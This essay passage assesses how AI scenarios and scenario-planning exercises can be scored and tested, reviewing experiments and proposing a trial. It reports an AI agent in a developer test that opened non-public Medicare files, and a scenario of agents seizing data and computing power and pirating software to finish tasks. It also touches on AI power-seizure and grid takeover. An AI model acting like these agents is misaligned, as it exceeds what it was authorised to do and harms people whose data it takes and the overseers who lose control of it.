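This table compares scenarios with other scenarios, so it doesn't show which ones came true. The scores are also hard to compare across the two editions because the office shifted the scale. "Open Frontier" scores only 1 for capability, although its AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. Its predecessor scored 3 with systems that the office called moderately capable. The score therefore fell even though the office's expectations of AI rose.

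To test the contents of the scenarios, somebody should list the important developments before rereading them. Any such list for 2026 would include agents that exceed their instructions. "Unpredictable Advanced AI" describes agents that pirate software and seize data and computing power to finish their tasks, which is close to what happened at the Medicare portal. But the scenario's agents come from open-source developers in the late 2020s, while the Medicare agent came from an internal test at OpenAI in 2026. The office used the scenario to argue that laws might have to cover anyone who adapts an open model. That may still prove right, but although the scenario anticipated the agents' behavior, it wouldn't have prepared a government for a late email from a large developer.

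"AI Disrupts the Workforce" was less accurate about causes. In its account of 2025, shortages of data centres push developers towards narrow systems that need less computing power. In fact, the largest technology firms more than doubled their capital spending between 2023 and 2025, and the most advanced systems became more general. Its predictions about jobs are for 2030, so it is too early to check them. One of them depends on robots and self-driving vehicles, but the 2026 update reports that 99% of AI adoption is for work done on computers.

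### Warnings that people act on

A scenario can look wrong because people acted on its warning. Suppose the invented software firm reads the scenario about its reviewers, hires more of them, and never has a payment failure. A grader who looks only for the failure will mark the scenario as a miss. It is fairer to check whether the earlier steps happened, such as agents producing more changes than the old team could have read, and whether other firms that kept small teams had failures. If both happened, the scenario probably described a real danger.

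An author can excuse any failed prediction of harm by claiming that someone heeded the warning and prevented it. To guard against this, the author should name in advance the action that would prevent the harm, and the grader should check whether anyone took it. If nobody did and the harm still didn't occur, the scenario was wrong about at least one link in its chain of events.

This is easier with the British scenarios because they explicitly leave out new British policy, and the office calls it implausible that the government would do nothing before 2030. If Britain regulates AI and avoids the harms in the scenarios, that won't be evidence against them.

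Until recently, the AI Futures Project was less clear about whether its forecasts allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention. It acknowledges that its earlier documents implied they did, while some of its forecasters were assuming no slowdowns. Its forecasts now describe what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. This is clearer but harder to score, because if superhuman coders are late and a government has restricted training in the meantime, a grader will have to estimate how much of the delay the restriction caused before deciding whether the forecast was wrong.

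## How scenarios change the judgement of people who use them

A firm that hires more reviewers after reading a scenario may never find out whether the scenario was accurate. The firm can still ask whether the scenario led it to a better decision than it would have made otherwise.

Much of the published evidence consists of success stories. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes how a scenario about a deregulated global market convinced managers at the parcel company UPS to invest in retail locations. The story doesn't show what UPS would have done without the scenario, or how many other firms held similar workshops and gained nothing. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* therefore recommends studying failures as carefully as successes.

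### What to measure

People who promote scenarios claim that using them widens the range of futures people consider, reduces overconfidence, improves decisions and gives a team a shared understanding. These claims need to be tested separately.

| Claimed benefit | What to measure | Result that could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wider ranges | The lowest and highest values a person considers, before and after | Ranges widen, but the true values fall inside them no more often. |
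| Less overconfidence | How often the true value falls inside a person's 90% range | People say they feel less sure, but their ranges are no better. |
| Better decisions | How well the chosen plan performs in futures the exercise did not cover | People rate their own decisions highly. |
| Shared understanding | How closely members' separate lists of causes agree | Members agree because one person dominated the discussion. |

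A 90% range is one that should contain the true value nine times out of ten. Anyone can achieve that with absurdly wide ranges, so a fair test has to penalise both width and misses. One standard score does this, with lower scores being better:

score = (u − l) + 20 × d

Here u and l are the upper and lower ends of the range, and d is how far outside it the true value falls, or zero if it falls inside. The 20 is 2 divided by the 10% probability that the range leaves out. Suppose one official expects AI agents to reach a time horizon of 20 to 40 hours next year, and another expects 10 to 90. If the true value is 35 hours, the first scores 20 and the second scores 80. If it is 50 hours, the first scores 220 and the second still scores 80.

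### Do scenarios make people less confident?

In *Multiple scenario development* (1993), the psychologist Paul Schoemaker tested how scenarios affect people's judgement. Business students estimated quantities related to a strategic issue of their choice, such as a profit margin, and gave a 90% range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges.

In an experiment that Kuhn and Sniezek reported in 1996, psychology undergraduates made long-range forecasts of figures such as Chicago's murder rate. Students who had used one or more scenarios were more confident than a control group. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment.

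The difference may come from the designs. Schoemaker's study had no control group, so answering the same questions twice could have caused some of the widening. His students also knew more about their subjects. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023), in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, report that they could not reproduce his result in a similar experiment. His finding is therefore weak support for the claim that scenarios correct overconfidence.

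Phadnis and colleagues studied experts instead of students. American transport agencies had invited company executives, government planners and others to assess investments such as highways, rail lines and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert filled in a questionnaire, studied one scenario, discussed it in a group and answered the questionnaire again. The researchers assigned the scenarios at random within each type of organisation. Later that day the experts compared the results from all the scenarios and answered the questionnaire a third time.

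At an ocean port, 70% of the 285 judgements had changed by the end of the day. Average confidence was 81% both before and after, because increases in some experts' confidence cancelled out decreases in others'. At a state transport department, 55% of 343 judgements changed, again without a clear overall shift in confidence, but support for the investments fell from 80% of judgements to 73%.

These workshops had no control group either, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. Nobody knows how many answers would have changed if the experts had simply filled in the questionnaire twice. The researchers also measured confidence in a recommendation rather than the width of a range, so their result doesn't directly contradict Schoemaker's.

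The wording of the task may affect people's judgement more than the scenario does. In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) showed 264 online participants diagrams of the causes behind British house prices and deaths from COVID-19. They asked different groups for "probable", "plausible" or "surprising" high and low values up to about a year ahead. For house prices, the gap between the two values averaged roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". For COVID-19 deaths, "surprising" again produced the widest ranges, but "plausible" and "probable" did not differ significantly.

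This is awkward for users of intuitive logics, who ask for plausible outcomes to get people to think beyond probable ones. Workshop organisers could easily ask for surprising outcomes instead. But the experiment's participants may have given surprising values only because they were told to, so the experiment doesn't show that they came to expect surprises or that their ranges became more accurate.

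### Imagining one future and comparing several

The findings are easier to reconcile if scenarios have two opposite effects. Imagining an outcome in detail can make it seem more likely, as it did for the forecasters in Istanbul who considered an invasion of Poland. But comparing several outcomes can make people less committed to the one they expected.

In the transport workshops, experts studied a single scenario and then judged each investment for the next 30 years in general. When they changed a judgement, the change still tended to fit the scenario they had studied. Of all the changed judgements, 47% became more favourable and 53% less favourable. The more favourable share was 63% for investments that were useful in the assigned scenario, and the less favourable share was 69% for those that were wasteful in it.

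Being randomly assigned a scenario is no evidence that it is likely, so experts should not have favoured it just because they had spent the morning on it. But they may also have learned something valid about an investment, such as a use for a rail line that they had never considered. The comparison is also partly circular, because the researchers measured the judgements of the same people whose votes had defined which investments were useful. Experts who had been certain at the start changed their judgements much less often, in only 37% of cases after one scenario.

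Presenting several scenarios doesn't always prevent this problem. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that scenario exercises led some experts to give competing outcomes probabilities that added up to more than 100%. Suppose an official gives a 30% chance that AI progress will slow by 2030, 50% that it will continue and 20% that it will accelerate. After reading a vivid story about each, the official gives 40%, 60% and 40%, which add up to 140%. Scaling these down to total 100% gives about 29%, 43% and 29%. Acceleration has still gained nine percentage points, and it's impossible to tell from the numbers whether the official learned something or was only impressed by a story.

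Schoemaker saw a possible benefit in this error. He suggested that a detailed story makes an extreme outcome more believable and so widens a range that was too narrow, with one bias counteracting another. If he was right, the same process could improve people's ranges while making their probabilities inconsistent. Derbyshire and colleagues consider this mechanism increasingly doubtful, partly because they tried to reproduce his result and failed.

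Montgomery and Nelson warn that decision-makers tend to anchor on a single future even when they have several scenarios. A workshop can reduce this risk by having each participant argue for more than one scenario before estimating any probabilities.

### Do people make better decisions?

In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf report an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, which makes people choose differently when the same facts are described as gains or as losses. It also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools. But Phadnis and colleagues point out that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. People who have just finished a demanding exercise may rate a decision highly because of the effort they put in. The framing result is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend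 on self-ratings.

In Gong, Lempert and colleagues' *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017), participants used software to recommend a way to manage a fishery. The software presented the future to some as scenarios and to others as forecasts. Both groups explored the options in similar ways, but the scenario group more often chose strategies that worked reasonably well across the whole range of uncertainty. This seems to be mainly because they paid more attention to the worst futures. Such caution is an improvement if a collapse of the fishery would be disastrous, but it could do more harm than good if the worst case is mild or very unlikely.

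The transport experts also became more cautious about committing themselves. For each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, 27 experts at a federal agency chose one of four ways to invest, from paying for specific projects to setting money aside and deciding later. After comparing scenarios, they chose the least flexible option in 50% of cases, down from 65%, and one of the two most flexible options in 34%, up from 20%. The questionnaire described how flexible each option was, which may have hinted at the desired answer. The analysis also treated the 351 answers as independent although they came from only 27 people, so the change may be less certain than it looks.

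Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, used a business game with a winning strategy, so they did not have to rely on players' opinions. Players needed to abandon an old strategy to succeed. Those who had imagined several futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy and therefore to switch. The exercise helped less if the old strategy had been very successful, though such players may need the most help to change course.

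Switching strategy was always the right choice in this game, so the game can't show whether scenarios improve judgement or only make people more willing to change. A firm with a sound plan could lose money if a workshop led it to drop that plan. A better test would include games in which the old strategy is still the best.

These experiments record judgements during an exercise or soon after it, so none of them shows what scenarios do for an organisation. Even Healey and Hodgkinson's success measure applies only inside a game. Phadnis and colleagues mention a 2001 field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profitability, but that may be because successful firms have more time and money for planning.

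The experiments also did not test AI scenarios. Their results may still apply to AI scenarios, since people probably react to a vivid story about AI much as they do to one about oil or transport. But the transport experts knew their subject well, and many readers of superintelligence scenarios have less knowledge to check the story against.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

A published scenario can influence people who never attended a workshop. If they respond to it, the probability in the forecast may no longer be correct. Suppose p is the published probability of a serious AI accident, and people take more precautions when p is higher. In an invented example, the true probability after they respond is:

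f(p) = 0.6 − 0.5p

If nobody were warned, the chance of an accident would be 60%. But if a forecaster publishes that figure, people take precautions that reduce the chance to 30%, and the warning looks exaggerated. Only a forecast of 40% stays correct after publication, because the precautions people take in response bring the chance to 40%. A forecaster who wants to be accurate should publish 40%, but one who wants to prevent the accident may prefer 60%.

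A forecast can also help to bring about what it predicts. Suppose governments respond to predictions of an arms race by joining it, so that the chance of a race is:

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p

Suppose the chance of an AI race is 20% if nobody publishes a forecast, but rises to 50% if someone publishes a forecast of 60%. If the race then happens, the forecaster will get credit for predicting a danger the forecast helped create. Scoring predictions against outcomes can't detect this, because the outcome already includes people's response to the forecast.

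Sarma and colleagues say that models of AI progress increasingly shape expectations and investment. Such forecasts could be partly self-fulfilling, because investors who expect rapid progress pay for more computing power, which speeds up progress. Measuring this effect would require knowing how much investors would have spent without the forecasts.

*AI 2027* could persuade one reader that AI development should slow down and another that the United States must win. The scenario had thousands of readers within months, and its lead author, Kokotajlo, has contacts among policy researchers, since Sarma and colleagues thank him for comments on their review for RAND. But being widely read by people interested in AI is different from influencing the public, whose attention to AI stayed far below what the scenario forecast.

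*AI 2040* recommends a plan, so readers should judge that plan by its effects and feasibility, and not treat its publication as evidence that governments will adopt it.

### Do catastrophic scenarios crowd out present harms?

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found many bold claims with little support, and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that stories of catastrophe already influence policy. In September 2023, for example, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about the "risk of extinction from AI" to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety, which issued the warning, also helped draft a Californian bill to require safety tests for AI models. The state's governor vetoed the bill.

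Some critics say that warnings of AI catastrophe draw money and attention away from harms that are already happening, such as the police use of AI against vulnerable groups and society's dependence on a few companies. Montgomery and Nelson offer a psychological reason to take this criticism seriously: frightening stories can make people neglect probability and ignore other scenarios. In their example, however, the well-known story of an AI that destroys humanity to make paperclips draws attention away from another catastrophe, not from present harms. They think that other catastrophe, in which an AI deliberately seizes power, is more likely.

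The examples from Europe and California show that warnings reached politicians, but not that politicians then did less about present harms. To establish a decline, researchers would have to compare the attention those harms received with the attention they would have received without the warnings. The statement that von der Leyen repeated was also a short appeal signed by experts and public figures, so it is little evidence of the effect of detailed scenarios.

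The division between future and present harms has also become less clear. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, nearly two years before OpenAI's agent opened non-public Medicare files. That intrusion was both a present harm and a small example of an AI system doing something its developer had not authorised. A rule requiring companies to report such incidents would help with both concerns.

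The AI Futures Project's responses to criticism of *AI 2027*, such as the note about its later medians, help prevent misreading. But the objection about crowding out would apply even to a perfectly accurate story.

Sarma and colleagues argue that preparing for difficult scenarios often produces tools that also work in easier ones. This is true of incident reporting, but the preparations for a surprise nuclear attack showed that it isn't true of every measure. Anyone who uses a catastrophic scenario to justify a policy should therefore say what the policy would do if the catastrophe never happened.

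Bareis and colleagues recommend shifting attention from the worst possible outcome to the conditions it would require, such as who owns the infrastructure and how institutions use AI. Scenario writers can do this while still describing the worst outcome. A story in which an AI system takes over a power grid should explain who connected the system to the grid and why nobody could disconnect it, both of which a regulator can investigate today.

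### A trial of AI scenarios

A trial could recruit teams of five officials who already share responsibility for a plan, such as a local council's response to cyberattacks. It would assign whole teams at random to one of three groups:

- One group reads four short AI scenarios with different outcomes.
- One reads a single dated scenario of the same total length.
- The control group reads a briefing of that length with the same facts, trends and forecasts, but no stories.

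All teams would get the same discussion time and the same kind of facilitator. *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (Crawford, 2021) found that even very small changes in information could bias how people think about scenarios, so the briefings need careful matching. If the control briefing sounded less threatening, the trial would partly measure the effect of that difference in tone.

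If everyone works alone, researchers need about 63 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between them. Members of a team influence one another, so a trial with teams needs more people. If differences between teams account for a fifth of the variation in answers, the number rises by a factor of 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.2, or 1.8. Each group then needs 113 people, which rounds up to 23 teams of five, for a total of 345 people across three groups. This is a large trial for one council but manageable for a national training programme.

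| Task | When | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Give 90% ranges for 20 quantities that will be known within a year | Before and after | Width at once, and accuracy when the answers arrive |
| Give separate probabilities for three outcomes, exactly one of which must happen | Before and after | Whether the probabilities add up to 100% |
| Advise two invented councils, only one of which should change its plan | After | Better judgement, as opposed to readiness to change |
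| List the five main causes of a possible failure, without consulting teammates | Before and after | Shared understanding |
| Rate concern about several present and future harms, then divide a budget between them | Before and after | Whether catastrophic stories crowd out present harms |

The last task needs both parts. With a fixed budget, more money for one harm always means less for another, even if people have become more worried about both. Assessors who don't know which group a team was in would test its advice to the invented councils against futures that no group had read about.

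Researchers would repeat the tasks with new questions after six months and inspect each team's actual plan after a year. They would count changes to budgets, staff and procedures, and ask the assessors whether each change strengthened the plan. Control teams could then receive the scenarios, which would give their employers a reason to take part and avoid the problem that left the transport workshops without a control group.

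Interviews before the trial would help explain the results. *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, which compares a successful exercise with a failed one, suggests that participants' answers before an exercise can show whether their organisation is ready to use scenarios. Warning signs include procrastination and passing decisions to others. If the scenarios helped only the teams that were ready for them, the average for all 23 teams would understate the scenarios' value to those teams and overstate it for the rest.
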